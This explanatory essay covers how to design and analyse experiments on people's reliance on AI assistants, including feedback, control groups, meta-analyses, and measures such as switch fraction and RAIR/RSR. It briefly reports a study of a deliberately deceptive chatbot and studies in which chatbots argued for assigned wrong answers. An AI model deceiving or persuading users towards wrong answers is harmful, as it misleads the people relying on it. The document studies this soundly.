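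The one-line hints in Experiment 3 stated only which answer was correct. They persuaded 17% of people, compared with 42% for conversations, so the chatbot's arguments mattered. When people had feedback, the track record also affected how they responded to hints. Jones and colleagues found that its effect on how often people switched did not differ significantly between hints and conversations. People may have learned how reliable the adviser was without forming any bond through conversation.

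The human advisers in Experiment 4 benefited much less from a good record than the chatbot, GPT-5, did. Jones and colleagues assigned the humans answers to defend, whatever they believed. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the chatbot recognised it as AI. A perfect record raised the chatbot's success from 55% to 90%. It raised a human's only from 45% to 51%, a difference that could easily be chance. The human advisers often explained correct answers badly, so participants may not have given them credit for being right. The abstract's figures for how often people trusted chatbots (83%) and humans (65%) cover all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant.

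Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and falls when people see errors. In Experiment 4, people accepted the chatbot's answer in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them, which left little room for a good record to raise that rate. An exploratory analysis with a fairer comparison found a rise from 74% to 90%, so trust probably does grow somewhat.

Participants without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they accepted the chatbot's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But rejecting several wrong answers didn't make them more cautious in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

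The experiments have limits that affect how far the numbers apply elsewhere. Participants earned nothing for being right, so they may have put little effort into resisting wrong advice. GPT-4.5 gave up its assigned position in about 8% of the conversations in Experiment 3, which made wrong advice look less persuasive. Five short conversations are also a small fraction of a regular user's experience with a chatbot.

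### When results carry over to another level of reliability

The accuracy formula predicts results for a better or worse assistant by changing r and assuming that A1 and A0 stay fixed. Jones and colleagues' third experiment tests this assumption for A0. Everyone in the fifth conversation had started with the right answer and received wrong advice, so A0 is the share of people who didn't switch.

| Accuracy with wrong advice (A0), Experiment 3 conversations | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
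|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 33% | 79% |
| Without feedback | 62% | 52% |

With feedback, A0 was 46 points lower for the chatbot with the perfect record. A researcher relying only on results from the chatbot that was always wrong would have predicted that 21% of people would accept an occasional error from a reliable chatbot, but 67% did. It is therefore unsafe to treat A1 and A0 as fixed wherever people can find out how often the assistant is right.

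Without feedback, the 10-point difference is in the opposite direction and could be chance. Keeping A0 fixed is safer here, although the evidence is imprecise. If the 97 people were split about evenly, the 95% interval for the effect of a perfect record on A0 runs from a loss of roughly 10 points to a gain of 30. Experiment 2 supports the same conclusion for questions on which people felt unsure, where switching rates were within two points of each other. It also covers a chatbot that was right half the time, as is usual in experiments like Shaw and Nave's.

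When people can learn from results how reliable an assistant is, the relationship between its reliability and their accuracy is a curve rather than a straight line. They follow the assistant less as it gets worse, so it does less harm than a straight line would predict. They also follow a better assistant more often, which means they gain more from its right answers and lose more from its wrong ones. A1 and A0 from a single experiment therefore describe people's behaviour at only one level of reliability.

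Participants in Shaw and Nave's first study got no feedback after each puzzle, so they couldn't learn from their results how often the chatbot was right. The projections from that study to other levels of reliability are therefore fairly safe, at least for people who don't already know how good the chatbot is. The motivated group in the third study did get feedback, so they could learn that the chatbot was often wrong and may have followed it less. They would have had good reason to rely more on a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, so the estimate that it would bring them to 77% accuracy is probably too low. Shaw and Nave always combined feedback with payment in that study, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

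In the video study, Møller and colleagues attribute the deceptive chatbot's influence partly to the two helpful rounds before it. Those rounds may have mattered less than they think, because people in the experiments without feedback already trusted a new chatbot. But participants in the video study could get a kind of feedback by checking answers against the videos, and those who did so in the helpful rounds would have seen that the chatbot was right.

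Before using fixed values, researchers should ask whether people in the setting they care about will find out how good the answers were. A programmer who runs the chatbot's code soon sees whether it works. Someone who asks about a historical event or a career decision may never learn whether the answer was good. It also helps to compare people's behaviour in the first and second halves of a study, since a steady change in how often they accept wrong answers would show that A0 is changing.

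### Most studies give people no chance to learn

Researchers rarely tell participants whether the assistant was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Only ten studies had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case, and none compared people with and without such feedback. The typical study had a single session with 30 cases and no practice.

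Synergy, the measure in this reanalysis, is positive when people with AI outperform both unaided people and the AI alone. Average synergy was −0.17 standard deviations without feedback and 0.12 with it. Both 95% intervals include zero, as does the interval for the difference. The difference was larger in studies that also explained the AI's advice. In those studies, synergy without feedback was −0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. With feedback it was 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, and the estimate came from only 24 of the 370 results.

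Berger and colleagues think feedback helps people learn when to trust an explanation. This is plausible, but studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in many other ways, and the researchers say that only experiments that vary feedback directly can show whether it does. Jones and colleagues did vary it, and found that people used it to adjust their trust. They didn't measure synergy, and in Experiment 3 feedback made people more likely to accept the reliable chatbot's one error. Feedback should still raise accuracy overall if such errors are rare enough.

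In three studies with results for each case, Berger and colleagues found that people gradually followed a better-performing AI more closely when they had useful signals about its performance. An average over all the cases in a study hides this change. If people take ten cases to learn that the AI is excellent, their average over a 30-case study will understate how well they do after a month of use.

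The reanalysis also cites an argument by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that many experiments don't give even a perfectly rational participant enough information to identify the right answer. Before calling participants biased, a researcher should work out what a sensible person could have done with the same information. If participants knew nothing about the assistant's accuracy and couldn't check its answers, following a wrong one is weak evidence of bias.

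Giving participants feedback makes an experiment less realistic if the researchers want to know how people use a chatbot for questions whose answers they never learn. Assigning feedback at random, as in Experiment 3, would often be better because it shows how much the result depends on feedback. At a minimum, the report should state what participants were told about the assistant, whether they had practice, and when they learned the correct answers.

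### Why rare errors may be easier to miss

People have less reason to check an assistant that rarely errs. Suppose checking is worth the effort only if it finds an error at least once in ten checks. A person who knows how reliable an assistant is would check every answer from one that is wrong half the time, and none from one that is wrong 5% of the time. They would catch all of the bad assistant's errors and accept all of the good one's. Both policies are sensible, but A0 would be far lower with the good assistant.

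Research on automation gives some support to this idea. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published experiments in which people operated a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, at a high or a low level, for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. When participants had no other tasks, they noticed failures very well whether or not the system's reliability varied.

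These experiments mainly compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so they don't directly show that people miss rare errors more than common ones. They do show that busy people can stop watching a system that behaves consistently. Someone who uses a dependable chatbot while answering emails and trying to finish a report is in a similar position. Participants in a reliance experiment usually have nothing else to do and may suspect that the researchers are testing them, so they are probably more alert than they would be at work.

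Jones and colleagues' first experiment is closer to an ordinary chatbot error. Among participants who received feedback, wrong advice in the fifth conversation persuaded 71% of those whose chatbot had been right in half of the earlier conversations, and 96% of those whose chatbot had been right in all of them. The groups had only 21 and 24 people, and the questions were ones they felt unsure about. Still, the results suggest that an experiment with an assistant that is wrong half the time can understate how readily people accept an error from one that is nearly always right.

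The more reliable assistant would still do much less damage in total. If those percentages held over 1,000 questions on which people felt unsure and the assistant disagreed with them, people would accept about 355 errors from an assistant that was wrong half the time and about 48 from one that was wrong 5% of the time. Each individual error matters more when a single one can do serious harm, as with the dose of a dangerous drug. A hospital choosing between the two assistants should take the more reliable one, but it shouldn't count on staff to catch the remaining errors.

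Researchers can measure whether people stay alert without showing each participant hundreds of answers. They could give participants a long run of correct answers, say nineteen, followed by a wrong one. They could then compare how many people accept it with how many accept the same wrong answer from an assistant that has made frequent errors. Jones and colleagues' fifth conversation works this way, but after only four answers. A better test would use a longer run, give participants other work to do at the same time, and put the error at an unpredictable point.

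## Choosing the control conditions

A control condition shows how people would have done without whatever the researchers are studying. Every reliance study needs to compare assisted people with people working alone and with the AI working alone, all on the same questions. The first comparison shows whether the assistant helps, and the second shows whether a person's involvement improves on the AI's own answers. The two often lead to opposite conclusions, so a study that makes only one can mislead.

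### Better than people, worse than the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Berger and colleagues later re-examined this meta-analysis. It included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

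| People with AI, compared with | All 370 results | AI better alone (249 results) | People better alone (121 results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.53 | 0.39 |

On average, people did much better with AI than without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The 95% intervals, 0.53 to 0.74 and −0.39 to −0.07, both exclude zero. A journalist could use these data to report that AI helps people, or that people and AI do worse together. The two figures for tasks at which people were better are identical because both rows then compare assisted people with unaided people. (The article's main text gives −0.54 and 0.46 for the split in the bottom row, from a model fitted to all the results at once.)

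The negative figure compares people working with AI against the stronger of the two alone. The combinations outperformed the weaker of the two by 1.14 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues write that the combinations performed worse than "either the human alone or the AI alone", which readers can easily take to mean worse than both.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 69%. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have gained another 4 by copying all its answers. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 90%.

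Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The bird result fits this explanation. People who copied the AI on randomly chosen images would have scored between 73% and 81%, so the participants must have chosen well when to copy it. The review result does not show that people could tell good advice from bad, because someone who copied the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and judged the rest alone would also have scored 69%.

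### How reliability affects the comparison with the AI

When researchers decide how often the assistant will be right, they also decide what score people must beat to outperform it. In Shaw and Nave's first study, for example, people answered 71.0% of the puzzles correctly when the chatbot was right (A1) and 31.5% when it was wrong (A0). If we assume that these figures stay the same at other levels of reliability, people with the chatbot outperform the chatbot when:

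(1 − r)·A0 > r·(1 − A1)

The left side is the share of questions on which the person is right and the chatbot wrong. The right side is the share on which the chatbot is right and the person wrong. Solving for r gives the level below which people outperform the chatbot:

r < A0 / (A0 + 1 − A1)

In Study 1, people with the chatbot would score the same as the chatbot alone if it were right 31.5 / (31.5 + 29.0), or about 52%, of the time. The break-even against working alone was 36%, so people with the chatbot outperform both the chatbot and unaided people only if the chatbot is right between 36% and 52% of the time. At 45%, they would score about 49%, roughly 4 points better than either. At 90%, they would score 21 points better than unaided people but 23 points worse than the chatbot. An experimenter who tested only the 45% chatbot would report that people and AI complement each other, while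 one who tested only the 90% chatbot would report that people make the AI's results worse.

The choice of tasks and systems also affects an average over many studies. The AI was better than people in two thirds of Vaccaro and colleagues' results. The average effect was −0.53 in those results and 0.39 in the results where people were better. Weighting these by the number of results gives −0.23, the overall effect they report. If people had been better in half of the results, the same calculation would give −0.07. The overall figure therefore partly reflects what researchers chose to study, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. The results also varied widely. Among the 315 that measured accuracy on decision tasks, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in 140.

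The 0.64 figure for the benefit over people working alone is probably too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person alone and the AI alone, perhaps because many researchers and journals care mainly about whether AI helps people.

### Objections from the reviewers

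One of the article's reviewers argued in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that average accuracy misses the main reason for keeping people involved. The reviewer pointed out that algorithms can already outperform people on bail predictions and radiology diagnoses, but we still want people to take part in these decisions because we worry about rare, serious mistakes. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system.

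Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 990 right. A person reviews them, corrects five of the ten errors and wrongly overturns 15 correct decisions. Accuracy falls from 99% to 98%. But if each AI error costs $10,000 and each wrongly overturned decision costs $100, the total cost falls from $100,000 to $51,500. A study that reported only accuracy would conclude that the person should accept all the AI's decisions.

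In response to the reviewer, Vaccaro and colleagues added the comparison with people alone and recommended that researchers weight errors by how serious they are. They conceded the point, but their results still have the problem because few experiments are large enough to show whether people catch rare errors. The reviewer also assumes that people do catch them, but the automation research described earlier suggests that busy people often stop watching a dependable system.

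Another reviewer objected to the term "weak synergy", which the revised manuscript used when people with AI outperformed either people alone or AI alone, but not both. The reviewer noted that people also do better with Google or PowerPoint, and that synergy should benefit both sides. Vaccaro and colleagues renamed the comparison with people alone "human augmentation" and kept "synergy" for results better than both. Other authors may use "synergy" more loosely, so readers should check which comparison it refers to.

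The reviewers also changed what the analysis covers. The first submission reviewed only 25 papers and added experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3. After reviewers called this too narrow, Vaccaro and colleagues dropped the experiments and expanded the review to 74 papers. A later reviewer complained that a single synergy figure hid the difference between tasks where people did better and tasks where the AI did better. Vaccaro and colleagues responded with the separate analyses in the table above.

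### Conditions that rule out other explanations

If people do better with an assistant than alone, its advice may have helped, but so may something that came with it, such as extra time or access to facts. Researchers can test these explanations by adding conditions.

| Extra condition | Explanation it tests | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| A second look at the question, without advice | People improve because they have more time | Only the improvement beyond the second look comes from the advice |
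| Ordinary web search | People improve because they can look things up | Equal accuracy means the assistant is no more accurate a source than search, though it may be faster |
| The same advice, attributed to a person | People respond to the AI label | Any difference comes from the label |
| A bare answer, without an explanation | Persuasive wording changes people's minds | If the explanation makes people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, it may be persuading them without informing them |
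| Uninformative advice, such as a randomly chosen option | Any suggestion attracts people | If people move towards random suggestions, some of their apparent trust in the assistant is a response to seeing any answer |
| Several levels of reliability | The result depends on how often the assistant was right | If the size or direction of the effect changes, a single level would have given a misleading answer |

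Few studies need all six. Researchers should choose the ones that test the explanations most likely to compete with their own.

Controlling for a second look matters most in two-stage designs, because people always have more time to think before their final answer. Suppose people score 50% at first and 62% after they see advice. If another group goes from 50% to 54% just by reconsidering without advice, the advice accounts for 8 of the 12 points.

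Cohen and colleagues' staged puzzle experiment also separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. In a third stage, after seeing the AI's answer, students saw either a written explanation or a heatmap and could revise again. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations seem to have made students more confident without making them more accurate. If the students had seen the answer and explanation together, the researchers might have credited the explanation with the gain in accuracy.

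The experiment had no group that reconsidered the puzzles without new information. Some of the 13-point gain may therefore have come from considering the puzzles a second time, and students may have become more confident after the third stage simply because they had thought about the puzzle three times. The experiment is better evidence that explanations didn't raise accuracy, because scores didn't improve in the third stage even though students had an explanation and more time.

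Explanations did help in Cohen and colleagues' logic experiment. Participants who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its written explanation scored 72.5%. The explanation raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of questions they got right despite wrong advice from 27.5% to 47.5%. An explanation that only made the AI more persuasive would have raised the first figure and lowered the second, so this one must have given people useful information about the problem. But the experiment had no unaided group, so we can't tell whether seeing the answer alone raised or lowered people's scores.

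Jones and colleagues' one-line hints were also a kind of bare answer, and they persuaded far fewer people than conversations did. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, explanations made almost no difference on average. People with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.25 standard deviations in experiments with explanations and by 0.21 in those without. The logic experiment shows that explanations can have large effects on particular tasks even when the average difference is small.

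### Comparing a chatbot with web search

Outside a laboratory, someone without a chatbot can usually search the web. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 online workers to make five choices, each between two sport utility vehicles. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. The researchers randomly assigned workers to an ordinary search engine or to a search tool based on GPT-3.5, which answered each query in plain language but couldn't hold a conversation. Both groups had a notepad, a short tutorial and a limit of ten searches per choice.

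Workers with the AI tool finished faster and used fewer but more complex queries than those with web search. The two groups were about equally accurate when the tool's information was right, but workers with the tool relied on it too much when it was wrong. If the control group had been unable to look anything up, most would have had to guess, and the tool would have appeared to make people far more accurate. The comparison with web search shows that the tool's main benefit was speed.

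Everyone's last choice involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The AI tool tended to give this car's cargo space with the seats up, although the task asked for the space with the seats folded down. Because the search-engine group also made this choice last, Spatharioti and colleagues could separate the effect of the tool's error from the effects of question difficulty and tiredness. They couldn't separate it from any trust that workers had built up over the first four choices. Putting the error at a random position would have solved this.

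In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues randomly gave some users colour-coded highlighting of information the AI tool was likely to have got wrong. These users noticed more errors and made more accurate decisions than users without the highlighting. Since both groups used the same tool, the improvement came from the highlighting.

### A weak assistant that still helped

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ten conditions to find out which parts of an assistant's output help people. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, asked online raters to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The assistant was an AI fact-checker they had trained, which searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about them and gave a judgement. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters were right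 75.1% of the time.

Jain and colleagues used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of these, while unaided raters were right about 69.3%. One group of raters worked without the fact-checker, and nine others saw different parts or arrangements of its output. All ten groups could do their own research online, so the comparison measured what the output added to web access.

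Only one form of assistance significantly raised accuracy overall. Raters who saw the search results and the selected quotations, but not the fact-checker's reasoning or judgement, were right 73.3% of the time. When the fact-checker's hidden judgement was correct, they scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was incorrect, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. (Weighted by how often the fact-checker was right, the two unaided scores come to about 67%, slightly below the reported 69.3%, so the overall gain was somewhere between 4 and 6 points.)

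Raters who also saw the reasoning and judgement scored 86% when the judgement was correct but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was incorrect, and these effects largely cancelled out. Raters who saw the search results without the selected quotations did about as well as unaided raters, so the benefit seems to have come from the quotations.

If Jain and colleagues had looked only at the scores of people alone and the AI alone, they might have concluded that the assistant couldn't help people with these sentences. But an AI can find useful evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The AI's score when it works alone measures only its conclusions, so researchers who want to know whether its evidence is useful have to show people that evidence separately.

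### Labels, random suggestions and levels of reliability

To test whether people respond to the AI label, researchers need to show identical text under an AI label and a human label. In Jones and colleagues' study, the human advisers wrote their own arguments, often poor ones, so comparing them with the chatbot doesn't isolate the effect of the label. Researchers can avoid deceiving participants by collecting answers from people and from an AI, and using only questions on which both gave the same answer in the same words, so that either label is true.

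What random suggestions measure depends on what participants know about them. On a puzzle with eight options, a random suggestion is right one time in eight. If participants think it comes from an ordinary AI, the experiment tests how they respond to a very unreliable assistant. If they know that a computer chose the option at random, they have no reason to follow it, so any movement towards it shows the effect of merely seeing a suggestion.

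Testing several levels of reliability shows whether the way people treat right and wrong answers depends on how often the assistant errs. Two levels are enough to detect a change in A1 or A0, but checking whether overall accuracy follows a straight line takes at least three, since a straight line fits any two points. Levels of 30%, 60% and 90% would cover most of the range, although the 90% group needs more participants or questions to measure A0 well because it sees few errors.

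### Keeping the groups comparable

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but researchers also have to run the conditions at the same time. Jain and colleagues collected ratings in several rounds from the same pool of people. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last as raters gained practice. They repeated the unaided condition in the round that tested the ten conditions, so that they wouldn't mistake the effect of practice for a benefit of assistance.

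One of their main comparisons lacks this protection. When the fact-checker judged the sentences it was confident about and unaided raters judged the other 280, total accuracy was 89.3%. With raters who saw the selected evidence, it was 91.3%. But the unaided ratings came from the first round, and the assisted ones came from a later round open to people who had already taken part. In the last round, unaided raters brought total accuracy to 90.3%, so practice may explain part of the 2-point gain. By then the evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy, and showing them the fact-checker's full output, with its judgement and confidence, significantly lowered it.

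Groups should also have equal time, unless the researchers want to study a difference in time. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether explanations help people who don't trust an AI enough. Participants who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision, to encourage them to read it. No group waited 15 seconds with only the AI's answer, so the delay may account for some of the benefit. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause after the AI's answer was enough to make people with high trust less likely to accept wrong advice. But a 10-second "AI is thinking" message before the answer did little for people with low trust.

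Researchers should pay every group by the same rule, but the same rule can still give groups different incentives. Cohen and colleagues paid students 10 shekels per correct answer, with a guaranteed minimum of 20 shekels. Unaided students solved about two and a half of the ten puzzles on average, and a student who expected to solve two would have earned nothing extra for trying. Assisted students averaged between five and six, so they had good reason to work for each answer. Spatharioti and colleagues paid workers a flat $4, which rewarded them for finishing quickly and may have discouraged them from checking the AI tool's answers.

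When people work under more than one condition, researchers should vary, or counterbalance, the order. For example, half could start with the assistant and half without it. If everyone works alone first, any improvement from practice will look like a benefit of the assistant. The effect of order can be large. In Cohen and colleagues' staged experiment, students who began with written explanations were right 43.1% of the time early on, compared with 20.0% for those who began with heatmaps. Cohen and colleagues caution that the sample was small, and the two blocks also used different AI models.

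Counterbalancing doesn't help if one condition permanently changes how people behave in the next. Someone who has read explanations of an AI's mistakes may remain suspicious after the explanations are removed. Srinivasan and Thomason used separate groups for this reason. The choice between designs also seems to affect results, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people by 0.74 standard deviations in within-person experiments and 0.52 in between-group ones. Practice may explain some of the difference, but the experiments also used different tasks and systems.

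Asking people about trust or confidence may change their behaviour too. Someone who has to rate an assistant after every answer may start looking for its mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants to rate their trust after each of 30 problems, checked whether the ratings affected how much people relied on the AI, and found no effect. But their participants learned the correct answer after every problem, so they already had a reason to think about how good the AI was. The finding is weaker evidence for studies without feedback, where the trust question may be the only thing that prompts people to think about it.

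A check can also find no effect because it is too small. With 30 people in each group, the number in the main experiments with science questions, researchers would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. The best check is to leave out the trust questions for a randomly chosen group, compare its accuracy and follow rate with everyone else's, and report the interval for each difference. Researchers who can't afford an extra group can ask about trust only at the end, although the answers may then reflect how people have just behaved.

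### Minimum designs for three aims

To measure whether an assistant benefits people, researchers should randomly assign participants to answer the same questions with or without it, and also score the assistant alone on those questions. The group without the assistant should have whatever people would otherwise use, often web search. The questions should come from the task the researchers want to draw conclusions about, and the report should state how often the assistant answered them correctly. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 140 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. The study also needs enough questions for its result to apply to other questions of the same kind.

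To measure deference, researchers need to randomly assign right and wrong advice on the same questions. They also need a group without advice to show how many people would have been right anyway. If all the advice is wrong, someone who rejects everything looks like an ideal user. Researchers should also record how reliable participants expect the assistant to be, since deferring to an assistant with a good record may be sensible. In a two-stage design, one group should reconsider its answers without advice. Anyone who claims that people defer to AI in particular also needs a group that sees the same advice attributed to a person.

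Predicting performance in use takes more work. The questions should be a sample of those people bring to the assistant, and the errors should be ones the assistant made itself. Participants should resemble the eventual users, decide for themselves when to consult the assistant, and learn about as often as they would in practice whether its answers were right. The comparison group should work the way people work now. The study should continue until performance settles, because the raters in Jain and colleagues' study stopped benefiting from the evidence once they had more practice. If a company is likely to replace the model, researchers should test several levels of reliability or repeat the study with the new model.

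Where a single error could do serious harm, researchers need to count such errors separately and test far more cases than they would to estimate average accuracy. Even if 300 cases produce no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

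## Measuring whether people followed the right advice

Control groups show how much an assistant changed people's accuracy. Researchers have to look at how people responded to each piece of advice to find out whether they accepted the right answers and rejected the wrong ones. They usually start with the follow rate, which is how often people's final answers match the advice, but an answer can match even when the advice had no effect on the person answering.

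### Agreement without influence

Suppose an AI helps a moderator decide whether each of 100 hotel reviews is genuine or fake. The table shows how well each would do alone.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator right alone | 50 | 10 |
| Moderator wrong alone | 30 | 10 |

The moderator would get 60 right alone, and the AI would get 80. Each question has only two possible answers, so the moderator and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 60 reviews. A moderator who never looked at the AI's answers would still agree with it 60% of the time.

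Now suppose the moderator does look. They keep their answer on those 60 reviews and follow the AI on 30 of the 40 disagreements, chosen at random. They can expect to get 75 reviews right: the 50 that both get right, 22.5 of the 30 that only the AI gets right, and 2.5 of the 10 that only the moderator gets right.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how people's view of their own competence affects reliance, gives formulas for two common follow rates:

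agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's / all decisions

switch fraction = answers switched to match the AI's / decisions on which the first answer differed

The moderator's agreement fraction is 90% and their switch fraction is 75%. The agreement fraction makes the moderator seem to defer to the AI almost every time, although the AI changed only 30 of their 100 answers. The switch fraction is a better measure of influence. As Raees and Papangelis point out, neither fraction shows whether the moderator was right to follow the advice. Each measure appears in eight of the 22 studies they reviewed.

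The denominator matters even more when people can choose whether to consult an assistant. Shaw and Nave report that participants in their first study followed the chatbot's wrong answers 79.8% of the time, counting only the puzzles on which they opened the chat. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, participants opened it on 52.8% of puzzles, so they consulted it and followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles. The 79.8% figure measures what people do with advice they have asked for, while the 42% figure measures how often the assistant's errors end up in their work.

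### Asking for an answer before showing the advice

Researchers need a two-stage design to measure a switch fraction, because they have to know what people thought before seeing the advice. Giving a first answer may make people stick to it, as Schoeffer and colleagues warned, or the effort of answering may prepare them better to judge the advice.

In 2021, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw an AI's recommendation with the question, and others saw it only after making their own prediction. The two groups were about equally accurate. But Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate but were slightly worse at choosing which recommendations to follow. Asking people to answer first can therefore change how they rely on an assistant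 even when it barely affects their accuracy.

Researchers who want to avoid this can estimate influence from a control group. Suppose 40% of unaided people choose option C on a puzzle, and 70% choose it when an AI recommends it. Among the 60% who would have chosen something else, half seem to have moved:

estimated switch fraction = (70% − 40%) / (100% − 40%) = 50%

This works only for groups, because it doesn't show which individuals changed their minds. It also assumes that the advice drives nobody away from option C. But the people who see the advice don't have to give a first answer. Researchers can also compare the result with the switch fraction from a two-stage version of the same study to see how much the first answer matters.

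### Weight on advice

When people estimate a number, they can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use *weight on advice*, also called weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift towards the AI on a continuous scale:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

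Suppose someone estimates that a flat rents for £1,000 a month, an AI estimates £1,600, and the person settles on £1,200. They moved £200 of the £600 between the two estimates, so their weight on advice is 33%. A weight of 0% means they ignored the advice, and 100% means they adopted it. On a yes-or-no question where the person and the AI disagree, the weight can only be 0% or 100%, so the average weight is the fraction of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer, called the switch fraction.

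The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It also gives strange results when the two are close. If the AI had estimated £1,010 and the person had settled on £1,050, the weight would be 500%. Researchers usually drop such cases or cap the values. Either choice can change the average, so they should report which they made.

The best weight to give the AI's estimate depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. When their errors are unrelated and equally likely to be too high or too low, the best weight is 50%, halfway between the two estimates, if their errors are typically the same size. If the AI's typical error is half the size of the person's, the best weight is 80%.

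An average weight also can't show whether people gave more weight to better advice. Someone who gives every piece of advice a weight of 50% has the same average as someone who gives 80% to the accurate half and 20% to the rest, but the second person would make better estimates. Researchers can tell these two people apart by calculating the weight separately for accurate and inaccurate advice.

### Schemmer and colleagues' two measures

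For questions with right and wrong answers, the most popular recent approach comes from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues. Raees and Papangelis found it in ten of the 22 studies they reviewed. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. The table shows the four possible outcomes and the number of reviews on which the moderator can expect each.

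| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 22.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | 7.5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 2.5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) | 7.5 |

The two measures are the rates at which people make the correct choice in each situation:

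relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

The moderator's RAIR is 22.5 / 30, or 75%, and their RSR is 2.5 / 10, or 25%. By the looser definition of over-reliance, which another ten of the studies used, the moderator over-relied on 17.5 of the 20 reviews the AI got wrong. But on ten of those 17.5 reviews, the moderator had the same wrong answer before seeing the advice.

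The moderator's two scores add up to 100%, which is the average total for people who pick at random which advice to follow. If they follow a share f of it, their RAIR is f and their RSR is 1 − f. A total above 100% means that they followed a larger share of the right advice than of the wrong advice. Neither measure is informative alone, because anyone can get a perfect RAIR by following all the advice or a perfect RSR by following none of it.

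In the fifth conversation of Jones and colleagues' third experiment, everyone started with the right answer and received wrong advice, so the share who kept their answer is an RSR. Among people who received feedback, that share was much higher for those whose chatbot had always been wrong, but they may simply have stopped following the chatbot. The result can't show whether they also got better at spotting errors, because the conversation included no right advice for them to reject.

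Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance, so at least five measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. In those studies, an intervention that made people ignore the AI would look like a success.

RAIR and RSR also don't show whether the advice helped overall. For yes-or-no questions on which people keep their answer when the AI agrees, the change in the number of correct answers is:

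gain = RAIR × (cases where only the AI is right) − (1 − RSR) × (cases where only the person is right)

For the moderator this is 0.75 × 30 − 0.75 × 10, a gain of 15 reviews. If the 30 and the 10 were swapped, a moderator with the same RAIR and RSR would lose 15. So readers need the number of cases in each situation as well as the two rates.

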